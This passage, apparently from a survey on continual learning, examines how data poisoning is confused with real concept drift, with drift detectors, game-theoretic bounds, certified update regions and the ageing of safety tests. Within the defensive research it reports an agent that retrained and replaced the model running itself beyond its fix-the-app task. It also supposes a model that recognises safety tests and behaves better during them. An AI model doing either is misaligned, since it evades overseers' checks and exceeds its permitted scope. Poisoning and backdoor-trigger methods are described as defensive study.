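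If all three hold, the learner has to respond to an attack and a real change in the same way, so it either adapts to the attack or fails to adapt to the change.

The first premise is hard to deny for malware detection. According to *Trident* (2026), malware writers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanners and revise them until no scanner detects them.

### One stream with two explanations

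Suppose a malware detector has learned that files compressed with a certain tool are usually malicious. Then hundreds of such files arrive labeled "harmless". A respectable software company may have started using the tool, or a malware writer may have uploaded the files to teach the detector to trust the tool, planning to use it on real malware later.

If an attack and a real change produce identical files and labels, the detector learns to trust the tool with the same probability, q, in both cases. It is then wrong with probability q if there is an attack and 1 − q if the change is real. These error probabilities add up to 1 whatever the learning method, so a larger network or a cleverer rule can reduce one only by increasing the other.

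If an attacker imitates a real change imperfectly, the differences can help the learner tell the two apart. The probability of mistaking an attack for a real change and the probability of the reverse mistake add up to at least 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance between the two data streams, or the largest difference in any event's probability under the two. If d is 0.3, for example, the error probabilities add up to at least 0.7.

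One explanation can be more likely than the other even when both would produce the same stream. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 5% chance of an attack, and that wrongly trusting the tool would do 100 times as much harm as blocking the company's software. Following the change has an expected harm of 0.05 × 100 = 5, while refusing it has an expected harm of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so the operator should refuse the change even though it is probably real.

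Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, made much the same argument in words. They wrote that a learner can't adapt to anything new if it treats all unfamiliar data as hostile. They also described two less obvious attacks. An attacker can send contradictory data during a real change to slow the learner down, or send strange examples that use up the time of the experts who label data.

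To distinguish the two, they assume that attacks come and go and make up a small part of the stream, while a real change becomes increasingly common. They built a detector that learns to compress and reconstruct recent data, and tracks whether its reconstruction errors are rising. It performed well in their tests. But the method depends on their assumption about attackers, because an attacker who can contribute enough data could imitate a gradual change.

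### What ordinary drift detectors find

Many systems include a drift detector, which raises an alarm when the data or the model's errors change. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) found a basic limitation in the two main types. Detectors that track a model's errors treat every alarm as a change in the right answers, even when only the mix of inputs has changed, while those that track inputs miss changes in the right answers altogether.

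Oda's own monitor made no mistakes about the type of change in 40 test runs. But knowing the type doesn't reveal the cause, because false labels alter the relation between inputs and answers in the data just as a real change in the world does.

Drift alarms may not fall on poisoned examples. In the household network experiments by Nwokoye and colleagues, none of a standard detector's alarms fell on an example with a flipped label. When they added noise to 40% of the inputs, only one of 24 alarms for one learner fell on an altered example.

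### The argument as a game

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, give a mathematical version for learners that use regularisation, such as EWC. After task t, the learner chooses the weights w that minimise

Lₜ(w) + ½(w − wₜ₋₁)ᵀHₜ(w − wₜ₋₁)

Here Lₜ is the average loss on the new task, and wₜ₋₁ is the previous set of weights. The matrix Hₜ sets how strongly the learner resists change in each direction. A very large Hₜ freezes the model.

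The attacker adds a change ηₜ to the task's data, with an average squared size of at most M. The defender chooses Hₜ to keep the excess risk R low, and the attacker chooses ηₜ to raise it:

min over Hₜ, max over ηₜ: Rₜ(wₜ)

The excess risk is the model's loss on all the tasks so far, minus the loss of the best single set of weights. The attacker knows the current model and data. A defence succeeds if the excess risk provably shrinks to zero as the number of tasks, T, grows.

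Hu and Duan classify attacks by frequency, size and shift. A frequent attacker poisons a fixed share of the tasks, while an infrequent one poisons a fixed number, such as ten, however long the stream becomes. An attack is unbounded if its size, M, grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks, T. It is shifted if its changes push the data in some direction on average, and unshifted if they average to zero.

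| Tasks poisoned | Size of each attack | Shift | Guarantee that the error vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | Bounded | Yes | None |
| Fixed share | Unbounded | Yes or no | None |
| Fixed number | Unbounded | Yes or no | Yes |
| Fixed share | Bounded | No | Yes |

### Why a steady shift defeats the learner

The proof needs only one weight. Suppose each task gives the tool-wear model one measured rate of wear, yₜ. Its update is then

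wₜ = cₜwₜ₋₁ + (1 − cₜ)(yₜ + ηₜ)

where cₜ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old weight that the learner keeps. Suppose the true rate is 0.15 mm per hour, the model starts at 0.12, and an attacker lowers every measurement by 0.05. If e₀ is the starting error and Δ is the attacker's shift, the average error after T tasks is

Δ + (c₁ × c₂ × … × c_T)(e₀ − Δ)

Here e₀ = −0.03 and Δ = −0.05. If the product of the c's shrinks to zero, the model loses all trace of its starting error but ends at 0.10, the attacker's target. If the model keeps more of its old weight, so that the product stays at 0.5, the attack moves it only to 0.11. But without an attack, that same model would have reached only 0.135 and never learned the true rate. No sequence of c's works both with and without an attack.

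A factory whose tools really wore at 0.10 mm per hour would produce the same measurements as this attack. Any learner that receives only these measurements must give the same answer for that factory and the attacked one, so the example is more general than the theorem.

Unshifted noise is different because it averages out. The final weight is a weighted average of the measurements, and the learner does best by weighting all T of them equally, which divides the variance of the noise by T. If the attacker's noise has a fixed variance M, the remaining variance, M/T, shrinks to zero as the learner sees more tasks, but if M grows in proportion to T, the remaining variance never shrinks.

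The theorem shows that bad cases exist for regularised learners, but not that every stream is one, and it doesn't cover learners that use replay. In the proof, the attacker poisons every task, the most extreme "fixed share". The world also never changes, so the learner has to correct only its own wrong starting point.

An attacker with a smaller share does limited damage, as in the linear model of poisoning described earlier. If the attacker shifts one task out of ten by 0.05, a learner that weights all tasks equally would be only 0.005 from the truth, an error a factory could probably tolerate.

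The same is true of the malware example. Suppose 52% of the files compressed with the tool are labeled harmless, and up to a tenth of the files may come from an attacker. Among the other files, the share labeled harmless could be anywhere from 47% to 58%, so the detector can't determine whether most of them are harmless, however many files it processes. If 70% of all the files were labeled harmless, the share among those not from the attacker would be between 67% and 78%, and the attacker couldn't change which label was in the majority.

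### A check on two consecutive updates

When the attacker poisons only a fixed number of tasks, clean tasks eventually outweigh small attacks. Large attacks could still do lasting damage, so the learner has to find and reject them. But an update that moves the weights unusually far can come from either an attack or a clean task that is repairing earlier damage to the model, so rejecting all such updates could also block repairs. Hu and Duan call this the attribution dilemma.

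Their solution compares each update with the one before. In the one-weight model with a constant c, let uₜ be the latest change in the weight. Their score then reduces to

d = |uₜ − c × uₜ₋₁| / (1 − c)

Take c = 0.5. The first model in the table is recovering from an old attack that left it at 0.05, and both its new measurements are clean. The second model is healthy until its latest measurement, which is false.

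| Model | Two measurements | Weight before and after each | Two updates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.125 | +0.05, +0.025 | 0 |
| Under attack | 0.15, 0.05 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.10 | 0, −0.05 | 0.10 |

Both models make an update of size 0.05, but only the one under attack gets a high score. With one weight, the score is the difference between the two measurements, because the older weight cancels out. For larger models, Hu and Duan use matrices to cancel the older weights in the directions that both tasks measure. Either task could be the false one when the score is high, so the system discards both updates and returns to the weights it had before them.

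The one-weight version also shows two ways the check can fail. A real, sudden drop in wear from 0.15 to 0.05 would also score 0.10, so the system would throw away the correct measurement. Two false measurements of 0.05 in a row would score zero against each other, so the check would detect only the start and end of a long attack.

Hu and Duan prove that if K of T tasks are poisoned, the final error is at most proportional to K²/T. Doubling the number of poisoned tasks quadruples this limit, and with K fixed, having ten times as many tasks in total cuts it to a tenth. The proof covers linear regression where the attacker changes only the labels. It assumes that the same true weights apply to every task, so the learner never has to tell a real change from an attack.

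When noise is frequent but bounded and unshifted, rejecting tasks would discard nearly everything, so the defender instead solves the game at each task and adjusts Hₜ. A clever attacker concentrates noise on the features the model is most sensitive to, and the adjusted Hₜ spreads that sensitivity over several directions. In a special case of linear regression, this provably limits the damage better than ordinary EWC, where a single weakly measured direction can dominate the error.

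### How well the detectors worked

To test the two-update check, Hu and Duan divided standard image datasets into 100 tasks of 500 images and poisoned ten of the tasks. One model was a small network trained from scratch. The other trained only a final layer on top of a large frozen network, and the attacker added 10 to each of the 768 numbers describing every image. The check detected all the attacks on both models, and accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked learner. On the second model, accuracy also stayed fairly steady without the defence, so an operator tracking only accuracy might have missed the attacks.

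They also tested a replay learner that kept five or ten clean images per class. It did better than EWC when attacks were rare, because replaying the clean images counteracted them, but worse when the attacker added carefully aimed noise to every task. So a store of clean examples helps, but it doesn't replace limits on how far new data can shift the model.

Pawlak and colleagues built a different detector for attacks that corrupt the images in one task. The system saves the model, trains on the new task, and compares the network's internal activity on that task's data before and after training. When a task is poisoned, the measured change tends to grow as the comparison includes more layers. If the change exceeds a threshold, the system restores the saved model and skips the task.

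The threshold is based on several training runs on an early task that the operator trusts. The next table shows four ways to set it from the range of values in those runs.

| Alarm threshold | Caught, all classes corrupted | Caught, half the classes corrupted | Clean tasks rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest clean value | 80% | 60% | 2% |
| 90th percentile | 85% | 70% | 2% |
| Highest value minus the interquartile range | 95% | 70% | 9% |
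| 75th percentile | 95% | 80% | 20% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of only 20 poisoned tasks, in which case one more detection would raise the detection rate by five points. The more damaging attack, which corrupts half the classes, was harder to detect.

False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If 80 of 1,000 tasks had half their classes corrupted, the 90th-percentile threshold would catch 56 attacks and reject about 20 clean tasks. The 75th-percentile threshold would catch 64 attacks but reject 184 clean tasks. The operator would stop eight more attacks but lose more than 160 chances for the system to learn something real.

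Both sets of experiments drew their clean tasks from a single image dataset, so they tested how well each detector separates poisoned images from ordinary variation among clean images. Neither included a sudden real change, such as a factory replacing its cameras, which could look much more like an attack.

### Limits that hold against any attacker

A detector that catches known attacks may fail against a new one, so some researchers look for proofs that cover every possible attacker. One example is the limit that Bose and colleagues compute for linear classifiers.

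The method is to choose a function λ of the model's weights. If λ stays within fixed limits, its average change over a long run is zero. The average damage can therefore never exceed the largest possible value of

damage now + expected change in λ at the next update

taken over all weights the model could have and all examples the attacker could submit. Any suitable λ gives a valid limit, and a computer searches for one that makes the limit low.

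An operator can then choose the learning rate and the regularisation by minimising the ordinary loss plus κ times the limit on damage. A larger κ makes the system more robust but somewhat less accurate when nobody is attacking. Bose and colleagues also applied this method to a simple reward model that scores how helpful a chatbot's answers are.

The proof assumes that the attacker controls a fixed share of the examples, that honest data come from one unchanging distribution, and that no example can be too extreme. Wang and Chaudhuri describe a simple way to enforce the last condition, which is to move any example outside a permitted range to the nearest point inside it. But the learner then can't adapt to a real change that goes beyond the range.

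With such a limit, the operator knows how bad an attack can get, but still can't tell whether a smaller drift is an attack or a real change.

Other theoretical work also depends on limiting what can change. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) studies learners that choose repeatedly among several advisers while an attacker falsifies some of the results. The extra loss grows only with the square root of the total falsification, so four times as much falsification roughly doubles it. Ito proves that no method can do much better.

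If the world can change in any way even without an attacker, such guarantees disappear. *Constrained Online Two-stage Stochastic Optimization* (2024) points out that the problem is then identical to facing an attacker, and that in general the average extra loss per step compared with the best policy is not guaranteed to shrink to zero.

These guarantees don't refute the argument, because they assume a limit on either how much of the data an attacker controls or how much the honest data can change.

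### Evidence from outside the stream

The third premise, that the learner has no evidence except the stream, is the easiest for an operator to make false. A malware company can examine some files itself, and a factory can measure some tools with instruments that the attacker can't reach. The argument then supports the narrower conclusion that a learner can safely follow an unexpected change only as fast as independent evidence for it arrives.

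An analyst can test whether a large apparent change is real by checking only a few files. Suppose 20% of the files compressed with the suspicious tool used to be harmless, and 90% now appear to be, based on the incoming data. The analyst examines five of these files, chosen at random, and accepts the change if at least three are harmless. This rule accepts a false change about 6% of the time and rejects a real one about 1% of the time. Confirming a smaller change, from 20% to 25%, would take hundreds of files.

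The analyst has to take the five files from customers' computers, not from the uploads. A malware writer can upload harmless files, and the analyst would then confirm that their labels are correct even though the files don't represent what customers receive.

Examining files is also slow. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) gives two options, having experts take programs apart by hand or running them in an isolated environment, and says that neither scales. The detector therefore has to wait or learn from files that nobody has checked.

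### Correct labels are not enough

An attack is still possible when every label is checked, as the clean-label attacks on images showed. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied a company that retrains its malware detector on unusual new files from platforms where anyone can upload. In their experiments, the company labels every file correctly. The attacker knows a tenth of the original training data, adds a hidden trigger to harmless files, and uploads them.

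The detector learns to associate the trigger with harmless software. On one dataset, the most successful version of the attack added 100 files with the trigger to more than 22,000 others, and the detector then classified all the malware carrying the trigger as harmless.

The attacker also has to get past a drift detector, which picks out the most unusual files for analysts to inspect. In one test, analysts could check 500 of about 6,200 new files. Some drift detectors became harder to evade as the attacker added more poison. These detectors learn to compress and reconstruct files, and they didn't have enough capacity to represent many triggered files close to ordinary harmless ones, so they placed the triggered files further away, where they looked unusual.

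This protection is a side effect of one design, and not every detector that Yang and colleagues tested had it. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026) supports the wider point with a proof that an attacker can make learning harder by adding only correctly labeled examples. An operator therefore needs trusted evidence about which files customers actually encounter, as well as trusted labels.

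### Sources and limits on contributors

Records of where data came from can distinguish an attack from a real change when the data alone can't. A real change is more likely if the files compressed with the new tool come from ten established software companies than if they all come from accounts opened last week.

An operator can require two independent suppliers to report a change before the model follows it. If each has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the other, the chance that both are compromised is 0.25%. But the model then has to wait for the second supplier, and it never learns a change that only one supplier sees. New contributors also have less influence, even though they may be the first to notice a change.

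Limiting how much any one contributor can change the model is another option. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) proves a bound for a method that adjusts a language model using people's preferences. If each round uses s preferences and the attacker controls m of them, the chance that the attacker alters the final model after b rounds is at most

(2m + 1) × b / √(2πs)

With a million preferences per round and ten rounds, an attacker who controls ten preferences has at most an 8% chance of changing the result. For an attacker who controls 100, the limit is 80%, which is a weak guarantee. More rounds also weaken it, so updating more often reduces the operator's protection.

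The bound applies only to that training method, and per-account limits help only if an attacker can't easily open more accounts. Ordinary feedback hardly diluted the fake financial news planted with votes, so an operator should look at an attacker's share of the feedback on the targeted subject as well as their share of all feedback.

### Waiting, slowing down and going back

Later events sometimes reveal the correct answer. A program that looked harmless may steal passwords, and a technician eventually measures a worn tool. An operator can hold back an update until such outcomes are known. However, a 30-day wait keeps the model at least 30 days behind the world, and some outcomes are never known, for example when a factory replaces a tool before anyone measures it.

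Slower updates reduce the effect of a short attack without requiring any new evidence. The table uses the tool-wear model with 2-hour tools, and each update keeps a share c of the old weight.

| Share of old weight kept, c | Distance moved towards a false value after 5 false measurements | Measurements needed to follow 90% of a real change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 92% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 41% | 22 |
| 0.99 | 5% | 230 |

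A patient attacker eventually reaches the target at any of these speeds. Slowing the learning mainly gives the operator time to find other evidence. The operator also has to slow it evenly, because Wang and Chaudhuri found that learners whose learning rates fall quickly were the most vulnerable.

A model can be updated less often without losing much accuracy. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) used 400 experiments to compare three policies: never retraining, retraining on a schedule, and retraining only after a drift alarm. Models retrained after an alarm were much more accurate than those never retrained and only slightly less accurate than those retrained on a schedule. The comparison didn't involve attackers, though, and an attacker who can set off the alarm can also choose when the model retrains.

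If an attack gets through anyway, the operator can restore an earlier version. This works only if someone notices the attack and can tell when it began. Restoring last month's malware detector removes the attacker's influence, but also everything the detector learned from legitimate files in that month. If the operator has kept the data and a record of its sources, they can retrain without the suspect files, but at Sophos a full retraining took about a week. Until it finishes, the restored detector may miss malware that the poisoned one had learned to catch.

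## What predictability means for a system that changes

An operator who checks a model's training data, slows its updates and keeps old versions ready still needs to know how the model will behave next month. People use "predictable" in at least three senses, and a model that keeps learning can be predictable in one sense but not the others.

### Three senses of predictability

Constancy means that the same input always gets the same output or, for a language model, which picks its words partly at random, the same probabilities. Bounded drift means that behaviour stays within a stated distance of the behaviour the developer tested. Forecastability means that someone who knows which data the system will receive can predict how it will behave afterwards.

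The tool-wear model is forecastable, but it is neither constant nor bounded. Suppose θ was 0.15 when the developer tested the model, and the factory then switches to an alloy that wears tools at 0.30 mm per hour. After five tools have been used for 2 hours each, the update rule puts θ at 0.288. Anyone who knew about the switch could have calculated this in advance, but the predicted wear for a tool used for 2 hours has still risen from 0.30 mm to 0.58 mm.

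A contrived learner shows the reverse. Its wear rate is 0.10 + 0.10s, where s lies between 0 and 1 and each update replaces s with 4s(1 − s). Gradient descent follows exactly this rule on the loss (4/3)s³ − (3/2)s² with a learning rate of 1. The wear rate always stays within 0.05 of the tested value of 0.15, but forecasts of it soon fail. The table shows two copies that start almost identically.

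| Updates | s in the first copy | s in the second copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.086 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.010 |
| 12 | 0.554 | 0.147 |

At the start, an operator who measured s to three decimal places couldn't tell the copies apart, but after 12 updates the copies have little in common.

Complete constancy would guarantee the other two properties, but an operator can check for it only on a sample of inputs. When gradient projection moved the two-weight model's weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1), its prediction for task A stayed at 1, while its prediction for the input (1, 0) fell from 0.5 to 0. An operator who tested only task A would have seen no change.

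*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, measures change between versions as the share of requests whose outcome differs. The outcome might be an answer, a refusal or a referral to a person. If 20 of 1,000 requests go from refused to answered and another 20 go the other way, the score is 4%, even though the refusal rate is the same. A right answer that becomes wrong doesn't affect the score, because the outcome is still "answer". The score also compares only consecutive versions. After ten updates that each score 4%, between 0% and 40% of outcomes could differ from those of the version the developer originally tested.

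### The argument that tests expire

Fazl Barez's Oxford AIGI article argues that a safety test of a continually learning system has a "half-life". The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A test supports claims about the model in the state in which someone tested it.
2. Updates change that state.
3. No known bound links the size or number of updates to the change in the behaviour that matters.
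4. The test's support therefore weakens as the system is used.

Barez imagines a coding assistant that passes tests for refusing to write malware and then learns from its users for six months. Its behaviour can change even without an attacker. Security researchers teach it about vulnerabilities during legitimate work. Other users object when it refuses, and because many of them have good reasons, it learns to refuse less. It might also learn to recognise safety tests by their formal style and be more careful in them than elsewhere.

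The half-life is only a figure of speech, because nobody knows the real chance that an update will break a tested behaviour, and successive updates aren't independent. If every update had an independent 1% chance of breaking the behaviour, the chance that it was intact would fall to half after 69 updates, or about two weeks at one update every five hours. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) also describes the ageing of evidence with an exponential curve, but only as a rule of thumb.

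### Frozen models in a changing world

Test results for frozen models can go out of date too. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, trained a small classifier on handwritten digits rotated by up to 10 degrees. With its weights unchanged, it classified every digit correctly at 10 to 20 degrees but only 22% at 90 to 120 degrees. *The AI Evaluability Gap* adds that users change their behaviour in response to a system, so the data it receives rarely stay similar to its test data.

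Freezing a model preserves its test results only for the kinds of input it was tested on, so the operator only has to watch for new kinds. If a model keeps learning, its performance on the old inputs may have changed as well. Whether that makes it a worse choice than a frozen model depends on how quickly conditions change. A factory that changes alloys every month may get better predictions from a learning model with outdated tests than from a frozen model tested on last year's tools.

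*Beyond Component Testing* (2026) proposes tying each retest to a claim instead of to a particular source of change. A claim that an assistant refuses malware requests would then be retested after a weight update, or after the operator gave the assistant a new tool or a new group of users.

An update can also make a model safer, in which case the old test understates its safety. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared old and new models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misbehaviour fell in five families and rose in four. Only two changes clearly exceeded sampling noise, and both were increases. Grok's rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8%, and GPT's rose by 14.9 percentage points. New releases change a model far more than a single online update does, so these figures don't give a rate for online learning,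 but they do show that one version's test results can't be assumed to hold for the next.

### Limits on drift

The third step is the most open to dispute, because researchers have proposed several limits on drift. Barez suggests requiring a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of its tested state, with an automatic retest if it moves too far. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* takes a similar position, expressing hope that companies won't publicly release agents whose updates can take them arbitrarily far from the tested version.

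It is difficult to choose which distance to measure. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the KL divergence on new-task data a powerful instrument for estimating forgetting, based on the close fit that Shenfeld and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues found a much looser link. Distance between weights is an even worse guide. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues trained pairs of models from nearly the same starting point and tested whether each pair had settled on different solutions. The distance between the weights tracked this closely in small image models but showed little or no relation to it in fine-tuned language models.

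Limits of this kind measure a proxy for behaviour, which may not track the behaviour itself. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) instead start with a stated requirement for the model's behaviour. They search for a region of weights around the tested model in which every point provably meets that requirement, then move any update that leaves the region back to its edge.

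In the two-weight model, for example, suppose the prediction for task A must stay between 0.8 and 1.2. The prediction is the sum of the weights, so keeping each weight between 0.4 and 0.6 guarantees this, and that box is a safe region. Training on task B would lower w₁ to 0, but the system stops it at 0.4. This keeps task A safe whatever data arrive, but leaves an error of 0.4 on task B.

The box limits each weight separately, as the diagonal version of EWC does, so it excludes the point (0, 1), which would have suited both tasks. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also allow slanted shapes, which could include that point.

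For a real network, the method calculates the highest and lowest output that any weights in the box could produce, layer by layer. This takes at most four times as much computation as running the model once. The method also allows for the limited number of test examples. With 1,000 held-out examples and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 3.9 percentage points, so certifying an error of at most 10% requires a calculated worst-case error of at most 6.1% on those examples.

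The guarantee holds even if an attacker chooses all the new data, which is more than most defences against poisoning can offer. But it covers only the stated requirement on the earlier kind of input, so a backdoor could still fit inside the region if its trigger never appears in the earlier data. The calculated limits also get looser as networks get deeper, which can leave the early layers almost unable to change. In the tests with language models, the researchers updated only the final layer and froze the rest, for tasks such as detecting hate speech.

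Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, apply the method to controllers that choose actions. An engineer lists which actions are unsafe in which situations, such as stepping towards a hole in the ice, and the system restricts updates to weights with which the controller never takes those actions in the original task. In two small grid worlds, the guarantee held while the controller learned a new task, whereas controllers trained with penalties such as EWC forgot their safe behaviour. Anisimov and colleagues explain that a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty but can't move the weights out of a certified region. They also criticise an earlier method because its limit on the probability of a violation rises with the length of the task, so for long enough tasks it rules nothing out.

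Barez's argument needs the third step to hold for every system, and that claim is therefore too strong. Bounds exist for small networks, for final layers and for requirements that an engineer can write down precisely. Neither group offers a bound for updates to a whole large language model, or for a requirement as loose as refusing harmful requests.

### Update gates

An update gate, such as Cursor's tests before each release, gives each version in use its own results, so the operator doesn't have to predict how far an update will change the system's behaviour. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), a paper on medical AI, describes such versioned models as a possible middle ground between locked models and those that learn continuously. It proposes measuring separately how much each version has learned, how much it could still gain by adapting to new data, and how much it has kept from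 earlier versions.

A gate supports only the claims that its tests cover. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that successful adaptation is not evidence that a system is still safe after the update, and finds little direct evidence so far to support certifying continuously updated systems automatically. *Thomson* (2026), on the continued training of large language models, notes that a model may get worse at exactly those abilities that tests of the new subject don't measure. Its evaluation therefore covers what has changed since the starting version, as well as how good the final version is.

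A small test can also miss damage. A model that answers 1% of harmful requests has about a 5% chance of answering none of 300 harmful prompts. A five-hour cycle produces about 1,750 updates a year. If one update in a hundred made the model this unsafe, a gate with 300 prompts would let roughly one of those updates through each year. The next gate would probably catch the fault five hours later, but only if it used fresh prompts, since a nearly identical model would probably pass the same 300 again. *RADE* recommends a fixed set of tests for detecting change, alongside a fresh set for new conditions.

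*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists what an operator needs in addition to tests, including a record of the training data behind each version, a comparison with the previous model, limits on the tasks each version may perform, and a way to roll it back. *Towards Safe World Models* also proposes keeping candidate data isolated until testing ends and releasing new versions gradually. These safeguards assume that updates go through this process. In Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 report, a coding agent was asked only to fix an application's wrong answers. It retrained and replaced the model that ran both the application and the agent itself.

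### Tests that become training data

Barez points out that a system which learns from everything it encounters also learns from its tests. Testing it more often may therefore make it better at passing tests without making it safer. An operator can prevent the system from learning directly from a test by testing a copy with learning switched off and then discarding the copy.

A developer who keeps adjusting the training until a version passes is fitting the model to the test, even if the test questions never enter the training data. Suppose a developer produces 20 harmful candidate updates, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. The problem is worse when the system writes its own tests. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work in which a revised system scored better on self-written tests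 but worse on a protected evaluation. Some tests therefore have to be kept from both the model and the people tuning it, which limits how often anyone can use them.

### Evaluating trajectories

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that testing after every update works for a narrow system with well-defined tasks. An operator could do this for one shared detector of faulty train wheels. But they argue that such testing isn't feasible for a general-purpose assistant that learns separately from each user, because there are too many tasks and copies. They want evaluators to study a system's trajectory, the path it takes as it learns.

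One proposal describes a system's behaviour at any moment by its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do). Evaluators would map the combinations the system can reach and estimate how likely ordinary use is to lead to a dangerous one. They would also forecast which combinations a particular deployed copy is moving toward. Mapping matters more for accidental drift, while forecasting matters more against an attacker because it may reveal that a series of inputs is pushing the system toward an unusual combination.

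Both would depend on a sandbox, a controlled setting in which many copies of the system learn over many sessions. Evaluators could write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to its answers, or let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals they would switch off its learning, test it, record the result and switch learning back on.

Each recording pairs a state and a series of inputs with the behaviour that followed. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose training a monitor on these pairs to forecast the behaviour of deployed copies, such as the chance that a copy's refusal rate will fall below 90% within a month. The monitor would have to be calibrated, so that events it gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. They cite a statistical model that already forecasts how a language model's answers change as evidence builds up in its context window. That is a much easier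 case, because the weights stay fixed.

Sandbox tests are informative only to the extent that the sandbox resembles real use. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that evaluators probably cannot recreate the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of deployment, and that even an imperfect imitation would be expensive. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that a system might behave differently if it detects that it is in a sandbox.

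### Chaos and hidden destinations

Forecasting also assumes that small differences in a system's state lead to small differences in its later behaviour. In a chaotic system they don't, which is why weather forecasts fail beyond a certain range even though meteorologists know the equations. If an error starts at size ε and grows at rate λ, after t updates it is about

ε × e^(λt)

In the contrived learner above, errors roughly double at each update, so measuring s a thousand times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about ten updates. Pacchiardi and colleagues think something similar is plausible in systems that update their weights, and note that users' reactions can make it better or worse.

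Kwok and colleagues copied a network during training, changed one copy, and then trained both on the same data in the same order. In a small image classifier, changing a single weight at the very start of training led the copies to different solutions, but halfway through, only very large changes had any effect. Networks already trained on another task were orders of magnitude more stable than untrained ones, although longer pre-training made some language models less stable during fine-tuning. The differences between copies did not grow exponentially.

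These results are mildly reassuring because deployed systems usually start from trained networks. But the experiments gave both copies identical data regardless of what they had learned. In deployment, a small difference between two copies' answers can change what their users do next, and therefore what data each copy learns from.

A system can also have several attractors, which are states that it moves towards and then tends to stay in. If a chatbot's users reward whichever style it already favours, a slightly blunt copy becomes very blunt and a slightly flattering one very flattering. If every copy in the sandbox started slightly blunt, evaluators would never see the flattering outcome. A single run can reveal a new attractor, but harmless runs can't prove that there are no others, however many are done. An attacker can also search for inputs that lead to a harmful one.

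Pacchiardi and colleagues regard whether real systems have either problem as a question for experiments. They also suggest designing learners that are easier to forecast. One option is a contractive update rule, like the wear model's, which brings different states closer together. If two copies of that model with different values of θ receive the same measurements from 2-hour tools, each update leaves 60% of the gap between them, so 8% remains after five updates. Another option is to limit how much experience a system accumulates to the range over which forecasts are reliable, with a circuit-breaker that pauses learning or restores an earlier state when forecasts become unreliable.

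But a predictable system can still be unsafe. Someone who knew that an attacker would keep reporting 0.20 mm of wear for every 2-hour tool could confidently forecast that θ would end at 0.10, the value the attacker wants.

### Copies that diverge

Suppose a supplier sells the same wear model, with θ at 0.15, to two factories. The first works a soft alloy that wears tools at 0.10 mm per hour, and the second works a hard alloy that wears them at 0.20 mm per hour. After each factory has used five tools for 2 hours each, θ is 0.104 in the first factory's copy and 0.196 in the second's. Both copies still share a product name and a set of test results, but neither gives the answers it gave in testing.

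The order of the data also matters. A copy that starts at 0.15 ends at 0.166 if it measures one tool at 0.30 mm per hour and then one at 0.10, but at 0.198 if it measures them in the opposite order. The effect can be much larger in language models, as it was when Llama learned three harmless tasks in different orders. Forecasting therefore requires knowing the order of the data as well as their content.

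Testing every copy in a large fleet may cost too much, so an operator might test a random sample. If 59 randomly chosen copies all pass, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the fleet would fail. In a fleet of 10,000, almost 500 copies could still fail. Sampling is good for finding faults that ordinary use produces in many copies, but it is likely to miss a handful of copies that an attacker has manipulated.

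Barez notes that when one copy causes harm, it is hard to tell whether the original training, the later learning or both caused it. He suggests requiring detailed logs of what each model learned after release. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* similarly argues for recording which weights, add-on parameters and safety filters were active when the harm occurred. Otherwise investigators may mistake damage from an update for an ordinary limitation of the model.

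### A naval design

Goodman and colleagues, of the US Naval Air Warfare Center, tried to combine these ideas in one system. They wanted software that would track activity on aircraft carrier decks and keep adapting to conditions at sea. They proposed to monitor, adapt and certify the system while it was in use.

Several small classifiers examine each image, and a manager weights their answers by the trust it assigns to each classifier. Every classifier has a reserve set of weights and an active set that keeps learning. The active set can replace the reserve only if it meets the safety and performance standards. The reserve must also either fail those standards or, if the operator has chosen to maximise performance, perform worse than the active set. A human supervisor must approve the swap unless the operator has turned that requirement off. A separate monitor keeps a test set to detect forgetting,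 and can alert users, start retraining or shut the system down.

The monitor can't measure accuracy on live images because they are unlabelled. It relies instead on trust scores, such as how closely a new image resembles the training data. These scores tracked accuracy in the experiments, but they are another proxy, and an attacker who could produce familiar-looking images might keep them high.

The experiments used rotated digits in place of ships' decks. When the rotation changed quickly, retraining made no significant difference. In a second set of trials, the rotation changed more slowly, and retraining kept the classifiers useful well beyond the angles they had originally learned. In those trials, the monitor also raised an alarm when versions with little or no adaptation began to fail. Each result is an average of only three runs.

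The design also included a predictor and a certifier. The predictor would generate the images likely to come next and simulate how the system would respond. The certifier would use those simulations to determine how long the system could safely run before its next inspection. Goodman and colleagues left testing both to future work.

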